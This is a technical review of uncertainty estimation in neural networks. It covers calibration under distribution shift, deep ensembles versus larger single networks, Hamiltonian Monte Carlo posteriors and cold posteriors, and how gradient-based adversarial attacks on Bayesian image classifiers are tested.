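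### Why a fitted temperature stops working

A temperature corrects a network's calibration error on familiar data, but the error on shifted data can be larger or in the opposite direction. Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes. Both are right on 95% of sharp images and 70% of blurred ones, and each gives the same confidence to every image of a given kind. Classifier A is over-confident on sharp images, and classifier B is under-confident on them.

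| | Confidence on sharp images | Fitted T | Confidence on blurred images, before scaling | Confidence on blurred images, after scaling | Accuracy on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

For A, scaling reduces the error on blurred images from 0.25 to 0.17. Removing the error would require a temperature of about 3.5. For B, scaling increases the error because the temperature that suits the sharp images raises confidence on all images.

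Classifier B resembles many ensembles, since the best temperature for an averaged prediction is often below 1. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this case with ensembles of three networks. Fitting a temperature after averaging gave the lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks, while fitting one to each member before averaging gave the lower ECE on shifted data. This is probably because averaging calibrated members produces under-confident predictions, which offsets some of the over-confidence caused by shift. The usual advice to average first and then calibrate therefore suits familiar data. Someone who expects a substantial shift, and can accept under-confident probabilities until it happens, should consider calibrating each member before averaging.

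For single networks, they found another remedy that takes little computation. To the images used for fitting the temperature, they added unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks, including the medical ones, and did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data, but it sometimes made calibration on familiar data much worse. With ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both kinds of data, so they advise against it there.

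### How far the 2019 findings hold now

The ranking has held for small image classifiers. Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the corruption test in 2026 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using only the most severe corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 |
| MC dropout | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 |

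The deep ensemble had the best NLL and ECE in this table, though not the best accuracy, but that ranking does not make its probabilities safe to use. Its ECE was about 30 times higher than the 0.007 it had on ordinary images. If nearly all of that error is over-confidence, its average confidence was about 78% while its accuracy was 57.5%.

Large pretrained models have not removed the problem either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. Half were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and most of the others on ordinary photographs. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features and tested it on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

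On clean images, the encoders pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on photographs both had an average ECE below 0.04. At the middle strength of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite group and 0.241 for the photograph group. Fitting a temperature on 400 clean images did not reduce these errors, which were then 0.403 and 0.251. The temperature raised the ECE of one encoder, Swin-Tiny, by 0.069, and it would also raise the ECE of classifier B above.

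Ensembles lowered the ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders tested with them. The average drop was about 0.04 for the satellite-pretrained group and less than 0.01 for the other group. For the encoder Prithvi, the ensemble improved calibration slightly at the middle strength and worsened it at full cloud.

But this is a weak test of deep ensembles. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on one fixed encoder, so all five received the same features, and the result is closer to the earlier ones for last-layer methods. Fine-tuning the whole network would not necessarily solve this. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to end up in the same loss basin, with too little diversity to improve much on a single model. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned ensembles had the best calibration overall, but the members came from a pool built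 on several pretrained models. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks should probably also start from different pretrained models.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. This change roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The improvement under cloud may not reflect robustness, because lower confidence alone can reduce ECE when accuracy has collapsed.

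Another approach is to stop training from creating so much confidence in the first place. Xie and colleagues noticed that calibration is often best early in training and then worsens while accuracy barely improves. They save the network from the epoch with the best validation ECE, and train with the loss

L = L_CE + α · KL(p_early ‖ p) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here L_CE is the NLL on the labels and p is the current prediction. The first penalty keeps p close to p_early, the saved network's prediction for the same image. The second keeps p close to q, which reflects how near the image's early features lie to the typical features of each class. Predictions for images that looked ambiguous early in training therefore stay somewhat uncertain, while ordinary training would push them towards full confidence. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 0.5% with the early network as the anchor and 2.1% with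 a more accurate network from late in training.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the method had a lower ECE than most of the alternatives at every corruption strength. Its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 1.3 points higher than that of ordinary training. The alternatives were other ways of training a single network. The method needs only one network at prediction time, but it was not compared with deep ensembles, so it is too early to recommend it as a replacement for them.

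### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one member, so its robustness might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble does better under shift than a single network that scores equally well on familiar data. They plotted error on shifted data against error on familiar data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. The points for single networks fell close to a line, so a network's error on familiar data largely predicted its error on shifted data. Ensembles of four networks fell on almost the same line, and they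 showed no visible advantage in NLL or Brier score either.

An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wide ResNet both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

These results are compatible with the wider-network test of Ovadia and colleagues, which shows that a modest increase in size was not enough to match the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, which is still far fewer than in an ensemble of ten, and they did not match the two models' accuracy on familiar data. Abe and colleagues show that a single network that performs as well as the ensemble on familiar data can be expected to do so on shifted data too.

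The evidence is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. A network's ECE on familiar data was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted data, so Abe and colleagues could not use ECE for the comparison and used a squared version instead. Ensembles had no advantage on this measure, but the ImageNet networks split by architecture into two groups, one well calibrated under shift and the other poorly calibrated. A practitioner therefore could not tell from calibration on familiar data which kind of network they had.

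Abe and colleagues also question the use of disagreement to recognize shift. Members do disagree more on shifted images, but each member is also less certain by itself. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same. Exact Bayesian inference on a small problem did not behave this way, and its variance stayed higher on the shifted inputs. (A later section looks at how HMC fares under shift in larger networks.)

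Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), two of whom had worked on the 2022 study, support the challenge with theory in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They analyse random-feature regressors, which resemble networks in which only the output layer is trained and the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. If each regressor has more features than training examples and is trained without a weight penalty, the average of infinitely many regressors gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide regressor, on both familiar and shifted inputs. With a small weight penalty, the predictions remain close.

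The variance between ensemble members therefore measures how far a typical member is from the infinitely wide model. This variance differs from the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, except under special assumptions about the features. The theory does not cover classification or networks that learn their own features, though small regression networks behaved similarly in the experiments.

Roschewitz and colleagues later found that ensembles were better calibrated under natural shift than their individual members, regardless of the calibration method. They did not test a larger single network with the same accuracy as the ensemble, so their results do not show whether the ensemble would be better calibrated than such a network.

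On balance, the challenge succeeds against the claim that ensembles have a special kind of robustness, but it does less damage to the case for using them. Abe and colleagues themselves call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network and say that training one large network to match it is not always straightforward. The wide network in their direct comparison may also have been inefficient. Dern and colleagues describe it as four times as wide as an ensemble member, which would give it about 16 times the member's weights, or four times as many as the whole ensemble. If a suitable large network already exists, it is worth comparing with an ensemble. If not, training four more copies of a network that works is easier.

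### Building a shift test

The best shifted data are real and labeled, for example from a hospital, scanner, region or month left out of training. If none exist, artificially corrupted data can replace them. The corruptions should imitate problems likely to occur in use and include several unrelated causes, as Lehmann and colleagues did with cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. For tabular data, one can randomize some categories or hold out extreme values.

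Damage added to test images must not change the correct answer, so Lehmann and colleagues added no artificial cloud to data whose labels marked real clouds. The damage should be added before pixel values are rescaled, because images in real use will also be damaged before that step. Every method should be tested on the same damaged images.

Each shift strength needs its own results, because an average over all five can hide a collapse at the highest strength. The main plot shows accuracy and average confidence at each strength. With 500 images and 70% accuracy, the measured accuracy typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, so a smaller gap between accuracy and confidence is weak evidence of miscalibration.

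In that plot, the typical failure appears as a drop in accuracy while confidence stays nearly flat. Withholding low-confidence predictions may then fail to help as well. For the satellite models, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest when images were clean. The gain shrank towards zero as the images became more damaged, and for a few encoders it became a slight loss, because many wrong answers were among the most confident. A system that sends only low-confidence predictions to human review would have missed those errors.

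A low ECE at the highest shift strength can also mislead, because the method may be under-confident on everything, like the Gaussian process above. The ECE on clean data should therefore be reported alongside it. Scores for ranking errors can seem to recover as accuracy approaches chance, because almost every answer is then wrong and few correct answers remain to separate from the errors.

Choosing a model by its calibration on clean data alone is close to choosing at random. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings of the encoders by ECE using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They found a τ of 0.07 between the rankings on clean data and under middle-strength cloud, and 0.72 between the rankings under middle-strength and full cloud. Calibration under a moderate shift is therefore a much better basis for choosing a model, provided that another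 kind of shift is held out for the final test.

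## Deciding whether a more exact posterior is worth having

Ensembles, dropout and the other methods tested on shifted data all approximate the posterior roughly. If averaging over the posterior is the right way to handle uncertainty about the weights, a closer approximation should give better probabilities. The closest one so far improved accuracy and likelihood on familiar images but made predictions much worse on corrupted ones, largely because of the prior, which better sampling can't fix.

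### What a very long HMC run found

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC, the sampling method used as the reference for the exact posterior, on a 20-layer ResNet and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took roughly an hour and needed about 70,000 steps, each with a gradient over the whole training set. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. The computation equalled more than 60 million training epochs, or passes through the data.

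They compared HMC with several methods that need far less computation. One was SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at one point. It is biased because it uses small batches of data and skips HMC's accept-or-reject step. A cyclical version adds momentum and a learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets.

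| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same class as HMC, ordinary | Same class as HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Cyclical SGLD with momentum | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
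| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |

(The HMC row compares each chain with the other two.) HMC also had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. When the inputs were corrupted, HMC's accuracy fell to that of a single network, six points below the ensemble. On most kinds of corruption, the average of all 720 networks did worse than one ordinarily trained network.

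HMC compared less favourably with other methods on calibration than on likelihood. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images it was under-confident, and both the deep ensemble and mean-field inference were better calibrated. On corrupted images its ECE was sometimes better than that of other methods and sometimes worse. It was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.853 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

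### The unlit pixel

A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explained the loss of accuracy. It begins with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the first layer's weight for it has no effect on the output, and the training data contain no information about that weight.

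Their Lemma 1 states this exactly. Let w be the weight on a pixel that is always zero in training, and let W′ be all the other weights. If the prior treats w as independent of W′, then

p(w, W′ | D) = p(w) · p(W′ | D)

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior factors into p(w) and p(W′), and the likelihood doesn't depend on w, so an exact sampler must keep drawing w from its prior, however many training images there are. Ordinary training with weight decay instead moves w towards its most probable value, which is zero for a prior centred on zero.

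Suppose a ReLU unit normally receives an input of 1 and is also connected to 100 border pixels that are black throughout training. The weights on these connections have independent Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If every border pixel has brightness v at test time, together they add a random amount to the unit's input, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × v × √100 = 5v.

| Brightness v | Standard deviation of the added input | Sampled networks in which the unit switches off | Average output over the posterior | Output after ordinary training |
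|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 42% | 2.53 | 1.00 |

Averaging doesn't cancel the disturbance, because a ReLU cuts off negative values and lets large positive ones through. The other units in the layer also get their own random disturbances, so each sampled network passes a scrambled pattern to the next layer.

Pixels that are always black are easy to find and remove, but the same problem arises whenever a linear combination of the inputs is constant in training. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. The difference keeps its prior distribution and multiplies any noise that makes the two pixels unequal. Convolutional layers have the same weakness if the relation holds within every patch the filter sees.

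This implies that noise should do more harm than rotating or shifting a digit, because noise breaks linear relations between pixels and the other two mostly preserve them. HMC did suffer most from noise and blur, and it held up well under rotation, scaling and shear. The most striking result came from the 20-layer ResNet on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where HMC's accuracy was 44% and an ordinary network's was 69%, even though HMC was more than five points ahead on undamaged images.

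Izmailov and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly on images of digits by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise reduced the HMC average's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network's. When the noise was instead added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

Their remedy is a prior for the first layer that follows the data:

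p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the sampled weights stay close to zero. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels. It made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many shifts, particularly noise, but HMC still did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. A second proposed prior constrains the sum of the weights to handle corruptions that change the average brightness.

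The problem lies in the prior rather than in Bayes' rule. Someone who believed that border pixels might matter as much as any others would be right to become unsure when those pixels lit up, but hardly anyone believes that. The usual prior assigns independent Gaussian distributions to the weights because they are convenient, and the exact posterior keeps that prior in directions in weight space that the data don't constrain.

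### Why cruder methods escape

A deep ensemble averages ordinary networks, in which weight decay has shrunk the unused weights to about zero. SWAG builds its Gaussian from the path of ordinary training, so its unused weights are also small. MC dropout switches units off in a network whose unused weights are already small. In all three methods, the small weights depend on weight decay. Without it, the unused weights stay at their random starting values, and a deep ensemble loses part of its protection.

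The robustness of mean-field inference is harder to explain. For a single black pixel it ought to fail too, since the ELBO is highest when the distribution of that pixel's weight equals its prior. It does have an advantage when the data constrain a combination of weights. In the earlier example of two weights with a nearly known sum, the variance of their difference under the mean-field Gaussian was only about a hundredth of the exact value. This narrowness makes mean-field networks over-confident between clusters of data, but it would also keep their predictions steady when noise makes two equal pixels differ. That probably accounts for part of their robustness.

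### Whether closeness to HMC predicts better uncertainty

The published HMC samples let other researchers measure how close a method comes to the reference. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) compared ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles of dropout networks. Each ensemble had 50 members, and each dropout network made one random pass per image.

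| Images | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Same class as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | HMC, three chains | 90.7% | 0.307 | 0.059 | – |
| | Deep ensemble | 88.8% | 0.339 | 0.028 | 92.5% |
| | Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 0.301 | 0.057 | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | HMC, three chains | 71.1% | 0.879 | 0.079 | – |
| | Deep ensemble | 78.5% | 0.647 | 0.042 | 79.8% |
| | Dropout ensemble | 76.3% | 0.713 | 0.064 | 83.1% |

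The dropout ensemble came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did and, like HMC, was more accurate on ordinary images, more sensitive to corruption and less well calibrated on both ordinary and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, however, the dropout ensemble was better calibrated on corrupted images, with an ECE of 0.089 compared with 0.115 for the deep ensemble, although it was still one point less accurate. Being closer to HMC therefore does not reliably worsen calibration.

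Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rates to match HMC, which accounts for some of the closeness. The measure is also weak because HMC is under-confident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a method can move its probabilities nearer to HMC's just by lowering its confidence.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the predicted probabilities of a wider range of methods were from HMC's. Ensembles of SWAG networks came very close to HMC, as did ensembles of networks fitted with iVON, a mean-field method that uses curvature to guide its steps. Even a single SWAG, iVON or MC dropout network was closer to HMC than a deep ensemble.

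That ranking was a poor guide to performance on real shifts. In the same study, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on wildlife photographs, satellite images and cell images, then tested them on images from cameras, years and laboratory batches that were not in the training data. On these three tasks, deep ensembles and other ensembles were better calibrated than any method that covers only one peak of the posterior. A single iVON network was barely better calibrated than an ordinary one on the satellite images. On a satellite-based regression task, where the networks were trained from scratch, the single iVON network did so badly that the researchers left it out of the comparison plot.

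Results on text were different. When they fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT on comments and product reviews, ensembles brought almost no benefit. They suspect that all the members ended up at the same peak of the posterior because all started from the same pretrained weights. Plain mean-field inference on the last layer gave the best accuracy. None of these tasks had an HMC reference, so nobody knows which method was closest to the posterior.

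### Whether the chains explored the whole posterior

HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run. The original study used a standard diagnostic to compare the spread across all three chains with the spread within each. The two nearly matched for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, which suggested that a single chain had covered most of the variation in the predictions. Some individual weights, however, clearly failed the same test.

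*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the same samples on corrupted images. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Chance variation from the limited number of samples can't explain this, because artificial chains made by resampling a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images in every condition. A fourth real chain would probably have produced predictions that the first three had missed.

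The measured gap between HMC and ensembles may therefore differ from the gap between the true posterior and ensembles, and distances from "the posterior" are distances from these 720 samples. This doesn't affect Lemma 1, which is about the exact posterior.

Sharma and colleagues also questioned whether every weight needs a distribution. They trained small regression networks, then ran HMC on only the largest weights and kept the rest fixed. On ordinary test data, sampling more weights helped at first and then stopped helping. When the test data came from a held-out middle range of one input feature, sampling more weights eventually made predictions worse.

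Larger networks showed a similar pattern with mean-field inference. On CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.862 for an ordinary network, 0.944 with distributions over all the weights and 0.834 with distributions over only the last block and output layer. The best choice of layers differed between methods, so it is worth tuning on held-out data. A full posterior over the weights can still be useful, but being "more Bayesian" is a weak reason to choose one.

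### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had already argued that the exact posterior is a poor target. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ ( p(D | w) p(w) )^(1/T)

This T changes the distribution over weights, whereas the T in temperature scaling divides the logits. T = 1 gives the exact posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. At T = 0.1, a Gaussian posterior has a tenth of its original variance, as if every training example had appeared ten times and the prior were also narrower.

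With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaging predictions over the posterior at temperature T = 1 did worse than a single ordinary network. Temperatures below 0.1 did better than both and also improved the Brier score and ECE. On film reviews, the best T was between 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had used cold posteriors (T < 1) with little comment, in one case because of a programming mistake.

The HMC study contradicted this, since its good results on ordinary images all came at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code that Wenzel's team published and traced the difference on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation, here random flips and crops of the training images.

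| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Separate for each image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Separate for each image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Lowering the posterior temperature T helped only with data augmentation. A plausible reason is that flips and crops add evidence while the likelihood still counts each image once, and a lower T makes up for the undercounting. On the film reviews, which were not augmented, the published code gave 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, while the original paper had reported 81%.

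Augmentation is one of several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, the prior alone and curation alone. Curation means keeping only images with clear labels when building a dataset. A label that several annotators had to agree on carries more evidence than a single opinion, and the usual likelihood again undercounts that evidence. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to identify.

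*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows more generally that a cold posterior can help only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. A wrong prior or likelihood is not enough by itself, because a wrong model can also overfit. This explains the scattered findings, since augmentation, curation and a poor prior can each give the data too little influence.

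The argument over causes matters little to someone who only wants good predictions on familiar images, since the best of the eight results in the table combines augmentation with T = 0.1. Cooling is less dependable under distribution shift. In the follow-up study, cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 made HMC more robust to some kinds of noise but worse on brightened or striped digits, and improved the average only slightly.

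### Finding out which part is at fault

Bad probabilities can come from the prior, the likelihood or the approximation, and only the last of these improves with a better sampler. The way to isolate it is to create data for which the prior and likelihood are right by construction. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, build on a test of this kind called simulation-based calibration checking:

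1. Draw a set of weights from the prior, and use that network to generate labels.
2. Fit the approximate posterior to those labels.
3. Record where the true value of some chosen quantity falls among the draws from the approximate posterior.
4. Repeat many times. If the approximation is good, the true value falls below the 10% point in 10% of the repetitions, below the 20% point in 20%, and so on.

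For a neural network, the quantity to check should be a prediction at a fixed input rather than a weight, because hidden units can swap places without changing the function. In one test, Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, so that a stated 90% interval would contain the truth only about 42% of the time. Their method estimated from simulations that the posterior needed widening by a factor of 3.08. They worked with small statistical models, and the method repeats the fit many times, which would be slow for a large network.

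Wenzel and colleagues had used a simpler version. They generated labels from small networks drawn from the prior, and both HMC and their faster sampler then predicted best at T = 1. This was good evidence that the sampler had not caused the cold posterior effect, at least in networks with ten units per layer. Such a test can miss faults that appear only on real data, because networks drawn from the prior may be very different from the function a user wants to learn.

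You can check the prior by drawing networks from it and running them on real inputs before any training. Wenzel's team found that a typical ResNet-20 drawn from a standard Gaussian prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. That is a poor starting belief, but changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect.

A prior that works well on familiar data can still hurt performance on other data. In the HMC study, three kinds of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews, and Gaussian priors with a wide range of variances worked well on CIFAR-10, even though the same type of prior badly hurt performance when the images were corrupted. A more revealing test is to add noise to held-out inputs along the directions in which the training data hardly vary. If the model average loses accuracy and an ordinary network with the same weight decay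 doesn't, the prior on the unused weights is probably the cause.

If the best temperature T is well below 1, the likelihood may be wrong. The user can check this by refitting without data augmentation at several temperatures. If the best T moves to about 1, the likelihood gave the augmented data too little weight, and the user can restore augmentation and choose T on held-out data. If the best T stays low, curated labels or the prior may be responsible.

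The approximation also needs to be checked on the real data, by running the method from several random starts and comparing the predictions on both familiar and shifted inputs. If separate runs disagree much more than resampled versions of one run, as the HMC chains did, each run has missed part of the posterior. Adding runs is then worth trying, and held-out NLL will show whether they help.

Sampling has become more practical, as Sommer and Rügamer argue, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of prior as under-examined, and they still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty. For a small regression problem, HMC is computationally feasible and was usually at least as good as the alternatives in the 2021 study. For an image classifier that will receive damaged inputs, more exact sampling under the standard prior could make predictions worse, and the same computing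 is better used to train an ensemble with weight decay.

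## Testing against deliberately altered inputs

An adversarial attack alters an image to make a particular network misclassify it, whereas noise and blur don't depend on the network. Approximate posteriors that perform fairly well on corrupted images offer little protection against these attacks. In the most thorough tests so far, accuracy fell below 7% for MC dropout, two forms of variational inference and even HMC.

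### How a small change alters the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. Attacks usually respect a limit ε on how far each pixel may move. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change η that raises the loss L the most:

maximize L(x + η, y), with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original input and y is its true label. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker raises the loss. The attacker then changes the image to raise the loss, leaving the trained weights fixed.

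A model can withstand random noise and still be easy to attack, because tiny changes chosen to do harm add up over many pixels. Suppose a two-class model computes its logit as a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in a small image, with each weight either +0.05 or −0.05, and gives the true class a probability of 0.95. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction lowers the logit by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the probability falls to 0.27. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, so the logit typically moves by only 0.14 and the probability stays between 0.94 and 0.96.

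Researchers have hoped that averaging over a posterior would protect against altered inputs in two ways. The average prediction may be harder to change, because an alteration that causes an error in one network may not cause one in the others. The networks' predictions may also differ more on altered inputs, so that high uncertainty can be used to detect them.

### The theoretical case

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. It must ignore every difference between inputs that doesn't affect the label, such as a small shift of a digit. Its epistemic uncertainty must also rise quickly enough as inputs move away from the training examples and the variants that differ from them only in these ways.

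The proof assumes that the model predicts the correct label with certainty on every training example. Because the model's output is continuous, its confidence in that label stays high in a small neighbourhood around each example. Outside these neighbourhoods, the condition on uncertainty keeps confidence low. An altered image therefore either keeps its correct label or gets a low-confidence prediction, which Gal and Smith do not count as adversarial. The theorem thus gives more reason to hope that altered images can be detected than that the model's answer will stay the same.

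Gal and Smith did not prove that any such network exists, and they found that MC dropout violates the condition on uncertainty. On handwritten digits, MC dropout had "holes", regions far from the training images where its uncertainty was close to zero but HMC's was high. Some images in these regions did not look like digits, but MC dropout still labelled them confidently.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that a Bayesian network's predictions can stay stable under such attacks. Real images fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data and infinite width, every network sampled from the posterior fits the labels perfectly on this sheet, so its loss can slope only in directions that leave the sheet. For each network whose loss slopes one way at a given image, another fits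 the data equally well and slopes the opposite way. If the prior is flat, the two are equally probable, so their gradients cancel when averaged.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) later described this cancellation as a conjecture, because a mirror-image network may exist without having the same posterior probability. The paper proved the cancellation for infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian priors, provided the data lie on a flat subspace.

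As a small example, suppose a change of size t moves an image off the sheet. One network gives the true class a logit of 3 − 20t, and its mirror image gives that class a logit of 3 + 20t. Averaging the two logits cancels the t terms and leaves 3 for any t.

| Networks averaged | Probability of the true class at t = 0 | At t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One, with logit 3 − 20t | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A mirror-image pair | 0.95 | 0.52 |
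| Two with 3 − 20t and one with 3 + 20t | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The pair of networks has zero gradient at the original image, but its confidence still collapses farther from that image. With three networks, the gradients don't fully cancel, and the answer changes. Practical methods differ from the theory in several ways.

| Assumption | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| The average is over the exact posterior | Dropout can remove a weight but never reverse its sign, and mean-field posteriors are often too narrow, so neither need contain mirror-image networks |
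| The network is infinitely wide | Some gradient remains |
| The loss is zero on all real data | Networks make errors on ordinary test images |
| The data lie on a flat subspace | Photographs generally do not |
| The attack relies on the gradient at the original image | An attacker can also use information from nearby images |

Averaging shrinks the gradient. In a toy regression by Bortolussi and colleagues, the average gradient in directions off the surface the data lie on was 0.056 for HMC with 16 hidden units and 0.013 with 512, compared with 0.434 and 0.123 for ordinary training. But an attack that uses only the gradient's sign does not depend on its size, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect no protection from networks trained on resampled data, because these networks differ along that surface rather than off it.

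### How a weak test can look like robustness

Carbone and colleagues supported their theorem with experiments on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. HMC's accuracy was 97% under a gradient attack that takes many small steps, but only 85% under random changes of the same size. They took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attack ineffective. Since the attack missed harmful changes that random guessing found, 97% overstates the model's true robustness.

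Gal and Smith's test of HMC has a similar warning sign, because the attack did little better than random noise. With perturbations limited to 0.1, the attack changed 14% of HMC's answers and noise changed 10%. On an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and noise changed 3%. The attack computed each gradient from one freshly sampled network, while HMC's answer is an average over many.

Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1 and its standard deviation between networks is 5. One network then gives the correct sign only 58% of the time, compared with 84% for an average over 25 networks and 98% for an average over 100. A test that samples too few networks partly follows noise, so its failure to change the model's prediction is weak evidence that the model is robust.

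The loss also has to match the prediction. With K sampled networks, there are two candidates:

average loss = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(y | x)

loss of the average = −log [ (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(y | x) ]

Suppose two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The slope of each network's own loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives the true class, so the slopes are 0.1 and 0.9. An attack on the average of the two losses therefore gives most weight to the network that is already wrong. The loss of the averaged prediction multiplies each slope by that network's share of the total probability, which makes both slopes 0.09, so an attack on this loss gives equal weight to the network that is still right.

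In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found faults of this kind in the code behind several positive results. Carbone's team had averaged gradients instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Very large logits had also caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. An attack can't change an image when the gradient is zero, and the unchanged image counts as a successful defence. All the code they examined applied the softmax function twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which hides from the attack most of the effect of changing an image.

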